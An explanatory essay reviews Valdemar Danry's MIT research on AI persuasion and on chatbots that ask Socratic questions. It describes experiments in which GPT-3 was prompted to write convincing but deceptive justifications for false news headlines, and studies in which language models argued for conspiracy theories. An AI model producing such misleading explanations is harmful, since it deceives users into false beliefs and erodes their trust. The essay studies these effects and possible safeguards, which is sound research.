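# Valdemar Danry on AI persuasion and AI that supports human reasoning

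## What does Valdemar Danry argue, and where?

Valdemar Danry is a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab. He studies how relying on AI affects people's reasoning, and he builds AI tools that he hopes will strengthen it. He argues that today's AI systems can mislead people and make them passive, but that the same technology, designed differently, could make them think harder. The public record of this argument consists of a few talk abstracts, a handful of quotations in the press, a master's thesis, and several experiments he ran with colleagues.

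He works in Fluid Interfaces, the research group of Pattie Maes, who also supervised the thesis. According to MIT Media Lab's profile *Valdemar Danry*, he designs "Socratic AI assistants" and wearable tools for thinking. The assistants are named after Socrates, who taught by asking questions. A Socratic assistant might ask a user who published a news story and what would show it to be true, whereas an ordinary chatbot tells the user that the story is fake.

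Danry came to this work from philosophy of mind, the branch of philosophy concerned with thought, experience and the self, according to *AI / XR Organs*, a page about one of his talks from the Croatian arts organisation Kontejner. MIT Media Lab's list of his publications reflects that background. Alongside the studies of reasoning, it includes a 2022 paper on people's sense of self when they integrate with computers and a 2024 paper on a wearable device that produces visual sensations by electrically stimulating the retina. The oldest entry, from 2020, combines the two interests in the "Wearable Reasoner", a wearable AI assistant intended to make its user more rational.

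Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, has supported some of this work. MIT Media Lab's *Valdemar Danry receives 2025 Google North America PhD Fellowship* (2025) announced an award that brings funding and a mentor from the company. Danry's teams have since published results that are unflattering to chatbots, so there is no obvious sign that the funding has made their findings less critical.

### Persuading, explaining and deceiving

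These AI systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on an enormous amount of text until it can predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The model then writes a reply by making that prediction over and over. Anku Rani, a doctoral student who led the group's chatbot trial with Danry, called the models "just statistical models" in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (June 2026), but granted that many impressive behaviours emerge when developers scale them up.

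A model that works this way can produce a fluent reason for a false statement as easily as for a true one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used this ability in their preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*. They showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a dozen sample explanations, then gave it a headline and the opening "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". GPT-3 could complete either one. One false headline claimed that the health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". When told to call it true, GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

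Persuading people means changing what they believe, by any means and in either direction. Explaining means giving reasons why something is so. Deceiving means leading someone into a false belief, and in ordinary speech it also requires intent. A chatbot that uses good reasons to talk a user out of believing a fake story persuades and explains without deceiving anybody.

Danry's group calls an AI-written explanation deceptive if it justifies a wrong verdict, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. The term therefore covers both a propagandist's output and an ordinary chatbot error that comes with reasons. This makes the research relevant to everyday use, though a reader who sees "deceptive" in a headline will probably picture the propagandist.

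The definition also depends heavily on someone knowing the right verdict. The preprint's table of examples labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange. If the experiment used the same labels, it counted anyone who accepted the correct explanation as deceived.

Danry and colleagues rank AI misinformation by how much support comes with it. A false headline without support ranks lowest, since readers can dismiss it as a baseless claim. A wrong classification comes next, in which an AI system mislabels the headline as "true" or "false" and lends it some authority. They regard the deceptive explanation as the subtlest kind, because it can connect correct facts in a misleading way.

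That last possibility is why the group cares about logical validity. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict it supports. In one of their headlines, the news channel Newsmax was planning to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump and anger at Fox News. The AI labelled this true on the grounds that Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both grounds could be correct even if Newsmax had no plans to expand, so the explanation is invalid, and a reader could notice this without checking any facts. An explanation can also be valid but false, and the reader can only discover that by checking whether the stated reason is true.

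### The 2026 talk

Danry's fullest statement of his argument is a talk, "AI & The Future of Critical Thinking", which he gave online on 5 March 2026 in a series run by the Media Lab's Advancing Humans with AI programme. No recording or transcript appears to be public, so this account relies on the talk's abstract, which refers to Danry in the third person and may not be entirely his own wording.

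In his abstract in MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series* (2026), Danry argues that AI systems now answer people's questions, shape their choices and subtly take over their thinking. "Left unchecked", he writes, they risk making people "passive, dependent, and less able to reason for ourselves". But he also argues that the same technologies might instead produce sharper thinkers, more curious learners and wiser decision-makers. He promises to present large-scale studies of where AI undermines people, along with new chat interfaces, wearables and "real-time signals" that help them reason clearly, question deeply and learn faster.

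Danry had used nearly the same text three months earlier. MIT Media Lab's *December 2025 Cohort* (2025), a brochure of researchers and their talks, has it under the more cheerful title "AI as a Cognitive Copilot: Designing Tools that Make Us Smarter". Nordic AI Summit's *AI & The Future of Critical Thinking* advertised another session, a thirty-minute talk with fifteen minutes of questions, for public officials, company leaders, educators and product designers. Its version warns that people may become "more passive and less able to reason", but omits the word "dependent". Dependence is the hardest part of the warning to establish, though the edit is too small to read much into.

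"Large-scale" describes some of the research better than the rest. The experiment on deceptive explanations had 1,192 participants, but the group's four-week trial of chatbot use, which is most directly relevant to passivity and dependence, had 67.

### What Danry has said in his own words

Direct quotations are few, and the most informative ones come from the June 2026 article about that trial. "AIs that 'tell' by providing direct answers are more likely to foster reliance," Danry told MIT News, whereas those that ask Socratic questions are better at getting people to learn to judge the truth for themselves. He added that "it's very much a trade-off between speed and effort." The abstracts don't mention this trade-off, and describe the new tools as helping people "learn faster". Both statements can be true, since a slow conversation may still be the quickest way to learn a skill. But someone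 who only wants to know whether a story is true will notice the extra time and effort immediately, and any benefit only later.

In the same article he said that people should avoid fully offloading to these models the critical tasks "that we want to be able to keep on doing", and called for "a new kind of AI literacy". His concern is limited to abilities worth keeping, and many people don't mind having lost others, such as long division. Which abilities are worth keeping is a value judgement that experiments can't settle.

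Conner-Simons repeats the remark about telling and asking word for word in *Your brain on AI*, a shorter article on the trial. So does Jude Cramer in a Fast Company piece, judging by the extract that MIT News reprinted. These three appearances should count as one statement. In an older interview, from 2023, Danry spoke to Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review about an experiment on AI that asks questions. Her article was *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*.

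Other remarks in the coverage come from his colleagues. Maes told MIT News that people who "delegate" their thinking will not get better at that kind of problem. A headline in MIT Media Lab's list of coverage attributes to Rani, not Danry, the warning that AI is making people worse at spotting lies. An unsigned account of the trial, MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, comes closest to the argument of the talk. It attributes the problem to how people use AI and how companies design it, and discusses when handing a task over is acceptable and when people need to keep the skill. This is the team's position, which Danry presumably shares.

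The Media Lab profile also says that The New York Times, Wired, Forbes, Scientific American, Time, The Guardian and TEDx have "featured" Danry's work. It gives no titles or dates, and a newspaper can feature a project without quoting every member of the team. The biography on Kontejner's page is more exact, saying that Time, The Guardian and others featured "his team's projects". No TEDx talk by Danry is easy to find. The list is evidence that the projects attracted attention, but it adds nothing about his views.

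### Where the view comes from

Danry was concerned with both the help and the harm technology can do before the 2026 talk. In "AI / XR Organs", an undated talk at Kontejner, Danry discussed artificial intelligence and extended reality (XR), a family of technologies that includes virtual reality headsets and glasses that overlay images on the world. In the abstract, Danry asks how people can use these technologies to lift cognition "beyond what was previously possible" without becoming too reliant on them. In the subtitle, Danry promises to reshape the senses as well as thought. By 2026 the abstracts no longer mentioned the senses, and Danry had the more modest aim that people should reason well and remain able to do so.

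Danry turned to reasoning in his master's thesis, *AI Enhanced Reasoning* (2023), which pursued three lines of work: AI systems that check an argument's logic and point out flaws, people's susceptibility to deceptive AI explanations, and a method he called AI-framed questioning, which turns an AI's explanation into a question for the user to answer. He concluded that well-designed systems can support reasoning and warned about overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The abstract mentions no study that followed people over weeks or months. So the concern about growing dependence came before the group had evidence about it, and the four-week trial came later.

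The definition of success also changed. MIT Media Lab's *AI Co-Reasoners* theme page describes research on systems that combine a human and an AI to process information and reason. According to the page, what "ultimately matters" is how the two perform together, and whether their joint decisions are fair, accurate and supportive of human agency. *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, adds the aim of improving users' own critical reasoning, through methods such as counter-arguments and immediate feedback on logic.

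These standards can conflict. In the four-week trial reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), people judged news about 21 percentage points more accurately with the chatbot's help, but they did not get better at judging it on their own. The chatbot was a success by the standard of joint performance. The 2026 talk is about how people do afterwards without the AI. Someone who expects always to have an AI available may reasonably ask why that should be the test. Danry's remark about tasks people want to keep doing is a partial answer.

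### Four claims to test

The abstracts and quotations run together four claims that could be true or false separately.

**AI explanations can mislead people.** Testing this requires randomly assigning people to see a wrong verdict either alone or with reasons, and recording their beliefs before and after. Any extra change in belief among those who saw the reasons comes from the reasons. Because the claim is only that explanations can mislead people, one sound experiment is enough to support it. The experiment by Danry and colleagues can't show how often people are misled in daily life, because that depends on how often chatbots are wrong, and the researchers deliberately made half of the AI's explanations deceptive.

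**Regular use makes people passive and dependent.** Testing this claim takes weeks or months of use, tests that people take without the AI, and a comparison group that does the same tasks with no chatbot. Without that group, a falling score might reflect boredom or harder questions. The claim also covers several outcomes. Researchers can measure passivity by whether people check an answer before accepting it, loss of ability by their unaided scores, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a felt need for it, by questionnaire. A person might rely on a chatbot for every fact without being emotionally dependent on it.

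**AI that asks questions improves reasoning.** This could mean that people give better answers while the AI is questioning them, or that they reason better later without it. An experiment that compares questions with explanations during the task can establish the immediate benefit. The "sharper thinkers" promised in the talk would require a lasting benefit, which only a later test without the AI can show.

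**The effects follow from design, and designers can change them.** The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups the same model and the same facts, and varies only whether the AI tells people things or asks them questions. Searching old conversations for styles that went with better scores would give weaker evidence, because keen users may both prompt a chatbot to ask more questions and do better afterwards because they are keen. A design that works in the laboratory may also fail outside it. If asking takes time and effort, as Danry says, people may not choose it when a direct answer is one click away, and companies may not offer anything slower.

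## Can AI explanations mislead people who think carefully?

Danry's claim that AI explanations can mislead people rests on one experiment, which his team has published more than once. The 2024 preprint pooled 1,192 people, about half of whom judged news headlines and the rest trivia. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the 589 Americans who judged headlines. The team presented this version at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, but it isn't a replication because it uses the same data.

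The experiment gives good evidence that a wrong verdict misleads people more when it comes with a reason. It gives much weaker evidence that deceptive explanations persuade better than honest ones, or that knowledgeable people are easier to fool.

### How the experiment worked

The team began with 40 true and false headlines. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each, and the team ranked them, preferring those that stayed close to the headline's subject and repeated few words. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, they checked the facts, then broke each explanation into premises and conclusions to judge whether it was logically valid. They discarded items until valid and invalid explanations were roughly balanced, which left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Because of this selection, participants saw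 GPT-3's better explanations rather than a random sample.

One of the false headlines was "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine". A participant first rated it on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw feedback from an AI system. For 289 participants, chosen at random, the feedback was only a verdict that the headline was true or false. The other 300 also saw an explanation. In the honest version, the headline was false because Biden had never owned property in Ukraine. In the deceptive version, it was true, with a citation to a Moscow Times report that bombs had hit a highway near the village "where Biden has a Villa". The participant could then adjust the earlier rating, and also rated their own knowledge of the topic.

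Everyone did this for 20 headlines, and the researchers disclosed only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive.

The paper's introduction has a more memorable example, invented as an illustration, in which a headline blames vaccine production for the climate crisis. An AI assistant defends the headline by citing freeze-drying and chromatography. Manufacturers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either emits much greenhouse gas. When the sceptical user turns to an official medical website, the assistant says the site's information is limited. No participant in the study rated this headline.

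### What a reason adds to a wrong verdict

Danry and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients, most of which are easy to mistake for points on the five-point scale. The coefficient of 0.32 for false headlines, for example, is how much more an explanation raised belief when the verdict was wrong than when it was right. Adding up the coefficients in the appendix gives the average final ratings, which are easier to interpret.

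| Final rating, 1 to 5 | Right verdict | Right verdict with reason | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

An incorrect verdict, even without a reason, caused most of the shift in belief. People who were told that a false headline was true believed it about 0.7 points more than people who were told it was false. For true headlines, the incorrect verdict lowered belief by about 1.0 point. Adding a reason moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases. The paper's coefficient for true headlines, −0.72, could easily make the effect of adding a reason seem nearly three times as large as it was.

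A quarter of a point is modest, but it reversed the order of the ratings. People still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones after a wrong verdict alone, but slightly less believable when the wrong verdict came with a reason. Because people were randomly assigned to see reasons or not, the difference can reasonably be attributed to the reasons.

The extra effect did not extend to trivia. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues found that explanations added nothing significant to a wrong verdict on statements such as "Monaco is the smallest country in the world". The bare verdict was already more powerful there, raising belief in false trivia by about 1.2 points. The authors suggest that people have little invested in trivia and need no persuading. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, so many may simply have had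 nothing to set against the AI's word. (The preprint's full list of statements labels the one about the black box correctly, so the mislabelled example in its methods section was probably a slip.)

The experiment also measured belief only moments after the feedback. Some people may have moved the slider because a researcher had just asked whether they wanted to, and nobody checked whether the new belief lasted until the next day. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and its explanations were a few sentences at most. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a current chatbot, which could be larger or smaller.

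### Do deceptive explanations beat honest ones?

More surprisingly, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, a result stated in both papers' titles. On false headlines, people moved the slider by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, the averages were 0.54 and 0.94. Danry and colleagues think novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as they are for the spread of fake news. The team had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not committed to it before collecting the data.

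Another possibility is that most people already leaned the right way, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. The paper has no table of first ratings, but they can be estimated from the final ratings and the changes. After honest explanations of false headlines, ratings fell by 0.39 points to 1.61, so they must have started near 2.0. After deceptive explanations, they rose by 0.68 points to 2.64, which also implies a start near 2.0. From there, a rating can fall by one point but rise by three. As a share of the available room, honest explanations had the larger effect, covering about 40% of it against 23% for deceptive ones.

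For true headlines, the same calculation gives a starting rating of about 3.25, which left more equal room for ratings to move up or down. Deceptive explanations still moved ratings further, covering about 42% of the available room, compared with 31% for honest ones. A shortage of room could therefore explain the whole result for false headlines, but probably not for true ones. Even with true headlines, though, someone who has already rated a headline as more likely true than false has little reason to move the slider when the AI agrees.

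A fairer test would start with people who are undecided. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could change belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People even rated the model as more informative when it was promoting the conspiracy. But arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversation.

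This supports a more limited claim than the one in Danry's titles. People don't seem to resist deceptive explanations any better than honest ones, which is worrying even if deceptive explanations aren't more persuasive.

### Does careful thinking protect people?

Danry and colleagues measured carefulness with a cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Earlier research had found that people who do well on such tests are better at spotting fake news. In this experiment, high scores gave no significant protection against wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. But the team used only three problems per person, a crude measure that could have missed a modest benefit.

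Their finding about knowledge is more striking, and I think it is overstated in the paper's conclusion.

They write that self-assessed knowledge "may even increase susceptibility" to false headlines that come with a deceptive explanation, perhaps through overconfidence. The coefficient behind this claim, 0.18, is again a difference between differences. After a wrong verdict with no explanation, participants who rated their knowledge one standard deviation above average believed false headlines about 0.16 points less than the average participant. When the verdict came with an explanation, that gap shrank to 0.05 points, so the explanation removed most of the advantage of feeling knowledgeable but did not reverse it. People who felt knowledgeable also believed true headlines more, by about 0.2 points, even after a deceptive explanation.

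Trust in AI made more difference. People who trusted the system more were more easily misled about false headlines, by roughly a third of a point for each standard deviation of trust, whether or not the AI gave a reason. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so finding the feedback convincing may have led them to report more trust.

Despite the weak results for reflection, Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people logic and critical thinking, because logically invalid explanations of false headlines persuaded their participants less than valid ones did (a coefficient of −0.35, or a gap of about 0.23 points in the final ratings). By contrast, in a 1978 experiment that the paper cites, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied more with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Danry and colleagues infer from their own result that some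 people noticed that the reason did not support the verdict, and that training could help more people notice.

The two findings can both be true. If an argument is so bad that almost anyone would doubt it, a test of reflectiveness won't predict who does. Several of the invalid explanations were that bad. GPT-3 supported a headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce with a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign, and a headline about Covid vaccines with a remark about measles. Rejecting these explanations depends more on paying attention to the subject than on training in logic.

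The comparison is also small. Only 11 headlines were false, 4 with valid deceptive explanations and 7 with invalid ones, and no headline had both kinds. The invalid group included "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", which many readers would doubt regardless of the AI's explanation. Some of the labels are debatable. The team classed the explanation about Biden's villa as valid, although bombs can hit a highway near a village without hitting a particular house in it. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference, so people gave up correct beliefs about as readily for invalid arguments as for valid ones.

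Nobody in the experiment received any training, so the recommendation remains a hypothesis. Logic also doesn't protect readers against explanations that are valid but false, and the AI's fluent reason may discourage them from checking the facts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some newer support for education more broadly, reporting the benefit in its title, though AI literacy is a different subject from logic.

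Experience doesn't seem to be enough either. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press article, describes a study by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. The researchers asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen real entries to a social-innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some also saw written explanations for those recommendations. Recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions. With explanations, evaluators followed the AI more often but decided no better, and they were especially likely to reject good entries when the AI wrongly told them to. According to the researchers, the explanations worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

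This fits Danry's results well, and comes from people doing a task they know. However, the correct answers were less certain than they are for headlines, which are true or false. An entry counted as "good" if a separate expert panel thought it should advance, and experts can be wrong about innovations.

### What makes an AI's reasons persuasive

Newer experiments suggest that the quantity of information matters a lot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, but AI still moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. After coaching from the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters tried again and narrowed the gap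 but didn't close it.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write like a human, with replies of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. The restrictions cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their minds, though something else that varies with the number of claims could be responsible. GPT-3's short explanations contained only a claim or two, which is one reason to expect a larger effect from its successors.

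Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no relationship to people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". These participants were reading long messages in a live conversation, with less chance to stop and check than someone studying a headline. Even so, the result weakens the hope that people will notice falsehoods unaided.

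An AI's tone also matters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people that varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident answers shifted people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. A chatbot that sounds measured may therefore be more persuasive than one that sounds certain, so people can't rely on a confident tone to warn them that they are being persuaded.

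### From the laboratory to daily life

All of these experiments showed an AI's argument to people who had agreed to read it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

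The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from Danry's experiment to "public opinion at scale", a phrase from his paper. Karthik Tadepalli makes a similar point about the whole field in a forum post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that there is no evidence so far of AI persuasion outside studies that matches the results within them.

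The objection is weaker against the everyday version of Danry's concern, in which someone asks a chatbot whether a headline is true. That person raised the topic and wants the answer, so they give the explanation their full attention. They may also have no settled view to defend, unlike someone with an opinion on economic policy. The eight-week trial did not test wrong answers to factual questions.

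The effects also fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the effect of one conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Because some of the effect remained, participants probably hadn't just been humouring the researchers. Nobody has run an equivalent follow-up for deceptive explanations of news.

### Safeguards and liability

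If neither reflection nor experience reliably protects people, it makes sense to consider what the companies that build the models could do. Danry and colleagues suggest changing the interface to make users wait, show them other perspectives, or ask them questions instead of giving answers. But they also write that developers may hold "some if not all of the responsibility" for what they release. Photocopiers have built-in mechanisms that prevent people from copying banknotes, and the team argues that lawmakers could similarly require developers to build in protections against deception before releasing a model, and make them liable if the protections don't work. They don't specify what standard a court would apply.

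The comparison helps show who should act, but a deceptive explanation is much harder to recognise than a banknote. A copier only has to detect a known design, while a language model would have to detect that its own reason is wrong or misleading. If it could always do that, there would be far fewer wrong explanations.

Deliberate deception is the easier part of the problem to address. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. So the kind of safeguards Danry's team wanted are feasible, at least in models that a company controls. But anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out the instruction or train away the refusals, a weakness the team acknowledges.

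Another option is to warn users. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment. A rule requiring this disclosure could help against a campaign's chatbot if the campaign obeyed it, but it would not help when an ordinary chatbot gives a wrong answer with a plausible reason, because that chatbot has no persuasive intent to disclose.

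## Does AI that asks questions improve people's reasoning?

Danry's group was building AI to help people reason before it ran experiments on AI that misleads them. An early tool told people whether an argument had evidence behind it, and a later one asked them to work out for themselves whether an argument was sound. Questions from AI have improved people's judgement in a few experiments, but mostly while the AI was still asking them, and there is little evidence that people reason better afterwards.

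### From telling to asking

Danry (2020), in *Wearable Reasoner*, described the early tool, a prototype wearable assistant meant to counter personal bias and misinformation. It checked whether a claim came with supporting evidence. The software that did this was right 90.5% of the time on average, according to *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, an article on the technology site Hackster.io. One version of the device told the wearer only whether a claim was supported, and the other also gave a sample of the evidence for supported claims. The team tested both on people evaluating spoken statements, and MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner* page reports that the version that gave evidence helped them tell supported statements from unsupported ones.

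The device checked only whether a claim came with any evidence. Heikkilä gives an example from the group's later work, a statement that video games make people aggressive because one gamer stabbed another after losing a match. That statement includes evidence, so such a device might well have passed it. The listener would still need to notice that one stabbing can't support a general conclusion about video games.

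The Hackster.io article also described "Orwellian overtones" in a voice that is always there to tell people what to believe. An AI that asks questions partly addresses this criticism because the listener has to supply the answer, though the AI still decides what to ask about.

### The 2023 experiment

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested AI-framed questioning, which turns an AI's explanation into a question. The 204 participants (210 according to the Media Lab's project page) judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some saw the AI's explanation, and some saw its question.

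One statement was that government action could not bring about equality of opportunity, since Britain's 2010 Equality Bill "ended up being repealed". People without help saw only this statement. An explanation of the flaw would be that the statement is illogical because one failed bill doesn't show that every other policy would fail. The question was whether the failure of one bill meant that no other government action could work. It appears in a screenshot in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers.

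People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who had no help or saw explanations. The difference was statistically significant, which means it was unlikely to be due to chance, but a designer would still need to know whether the improvement was large enough to be worth the extra effort. Questions also made people want to check other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

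This result is promising but limited, because the AI in the experiment was always correct. Anyone who agreed with all its explanations would have scored perfectly, so the explanations can only have done worse than the questions because some people disagreed with them or ignored them. The experiment shows that a question can get a correct judgement across better than an explanation can, but not that questions protect people from an AI that is wrong, which was the problem in the group's work on deceptive explanations.

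The reported gain is also specific to flawed statements. A method that made people more suspicious of everything would help them catch bad arguments and make them want more sources, but it would also lead them to reject good arguments. The gain shows better discernment only if people don't get correspondingly worse at judging sound statements.

The wording of the questions probably helped as well. Few people will answer yes when asked whether one failed bill proves that all government action must fail. The question is nearly as much of a hint as the explanation, but it is more tactful, which may matter a lot on divisive subjects. Someone who dislikes being corrected by a machine might accept the same correction phrased as a question.

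Danry told Heikkilä that participants "felt that they were the ones who arrived at the answers". That feeling is valuable if it makes people more willing to think, but it is a poor measure of how independently they thought, because the AI had already found the flaw and pointed them towards it.

The method also suits logic unusually well, because people can judge logic without checking any facts. A question may not help when the facts are wrong, as they were in the equality example. Parliament passed the bill as the Equality Act 2010 and had not repealed it, so the statement's evidence was false as well as insufficient. Someone could answer the AI's question correctly and still believe that Parliament had repealed the act.

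### Convenience, friction and real work

In Heikkilä's article, three researchers from outside the team commented on the experiment. Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubted that people will often choose to think critically when they can have a convenient answer instead. Lior Zalmanson of Tel Aviv University thought the inconvenience was useful because it makes people pause before they accept what an AI tells them. Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago wanted to see the method tested in the real world.

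Viégas and Zalmanson may both be right. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that ask users to clarify their requests, cites earlier experiments in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance but received less favourable ratings. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction could therefore keep ineffective explanations instead of prompts that reduce overreliance.

*Engaging with AI* (2025), an independent experiment, fills one gap left by the 2023 study by testing an AI that was sometimes wrong. It compared several ways of supporting people who make high-stakes decisions with an AI's advice. When the AI added reflective questions, people got significantly better between phases of the experiment at following its correct suggestions and rejecting its incorrect ones. With written explanations, their reliance on the AI stayed about the same. The researchers warn that questions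 can also overload people, who may then overthink or reject good advice. Still, the study provides better evidence on overreliance than the group's own experiment.

Professionals may be harder to help. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that resembled software clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain. It predicted the chance of success for each of three treatments and displayed questions alongside the predictions. One question was whether a patient's expectation of recovery could be changed, because changing it would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from about 23% to 46%.

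The six spine specialists who tried it generally thought the questions would not be particularly helpful. They already considered some of the factors, such as previous operations, and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important. But they could imagine the questions being useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices who might otherwise just follow the prediction. A novice might not realise that the software can give far too much weight to an operation from 20 years ago.

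Six interviews can't show whether the questions would have improved any decisions, and clinicians may not be good judges of what they overlook. Still, their reasons suggest that experts need questions about things that aren't already part of their routine, whereas even an obvious question may be new to a member of the public judging a bad argument about video games. Fischer and colleagues conclude that a question should also fit the context, come at the right time, be possible to answer and act on, and not demand too much. Questions from a chatbot simply told to "ask Socratic questions" would meet few of these conditions reliably.

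### Does the benefit last?

The group examined lasting effects most closely in the four-week trial in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. The team recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 more failed attention checks, leaving 67.

The study had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants first judged four news items, two real and two fake, each an image with a headline or caption. One real item showed the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 reassembled in a hangar on Long Island. One fake item showed the World Economic Forum in Davos, supposedly meeting to discuss the "further exploitation of global financial systems". Participants then discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

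With the chatbot, accuracy rose by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. People who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so the results cover only items it had answered correctly. If they had kept those six, the chatbot would presumably have argued for the wrong answer just as persuasively.

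After four weeks, people's accuracy without the chatbot had fallen by 6.8 points on the items they judged at the start of each session, a difference that could easily be chance. On the new items at the end of each session it had fallen by 15.3 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and almost all of that decline was on fake items. The researchers suggest that the end-of-session scores may have fallen more because of dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue. The trial can't separate these explanations because no comparison group did the same tasks without AI. The trial is much stronger evidence that four weeks of conversation failed to teach the skill than that the conversations damaged it.

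Many participants nevertheless thought they had learned something. The researchers classed 27% of them as "Progressive Learners", who began sceptical and came to trust the chatbot. One said at first that it had taught them nothing, but four weeks later said it had taught them to check a story against several sources. This matters for Fischer and colleagues' proposal to measure tools for thought partly by asking users whether the tool helped them consider their options, because people can sincerely report learning that doesn't show in their scores.

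However, the categories are loose. The paper cites one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" first as evidence of growing scepticism and then as an illustration of growing dependence.

#### Did the chatbot ask or tell?

The chatbot both asked questions and gave answers, but it was mainly meant to persuade. The researchers instructed it to acknowledge a person's reasoning, present evidence from a Google search, and lead them towards the right answer. If the person was already right, it reinforced their view. The researchers then used a language model to label the strategies in the conversations. Guiding questions appeared in 83% of the cases analysed, but in 58% the chatbot gave away the answer at the start. It also seems to have asked less as the weeks went on. The share of its messages that probed the user's thinking fell from about 36% to 26%, although that drop narrowly missed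 statistical significance.

The trial therefore isn't a fair test of AI-framed questioning, which leaves the decision to the user. It does count against simply adding a few questions to a chatbot that then gives the answer, because most of these conversations included questions and people still didn't learn.

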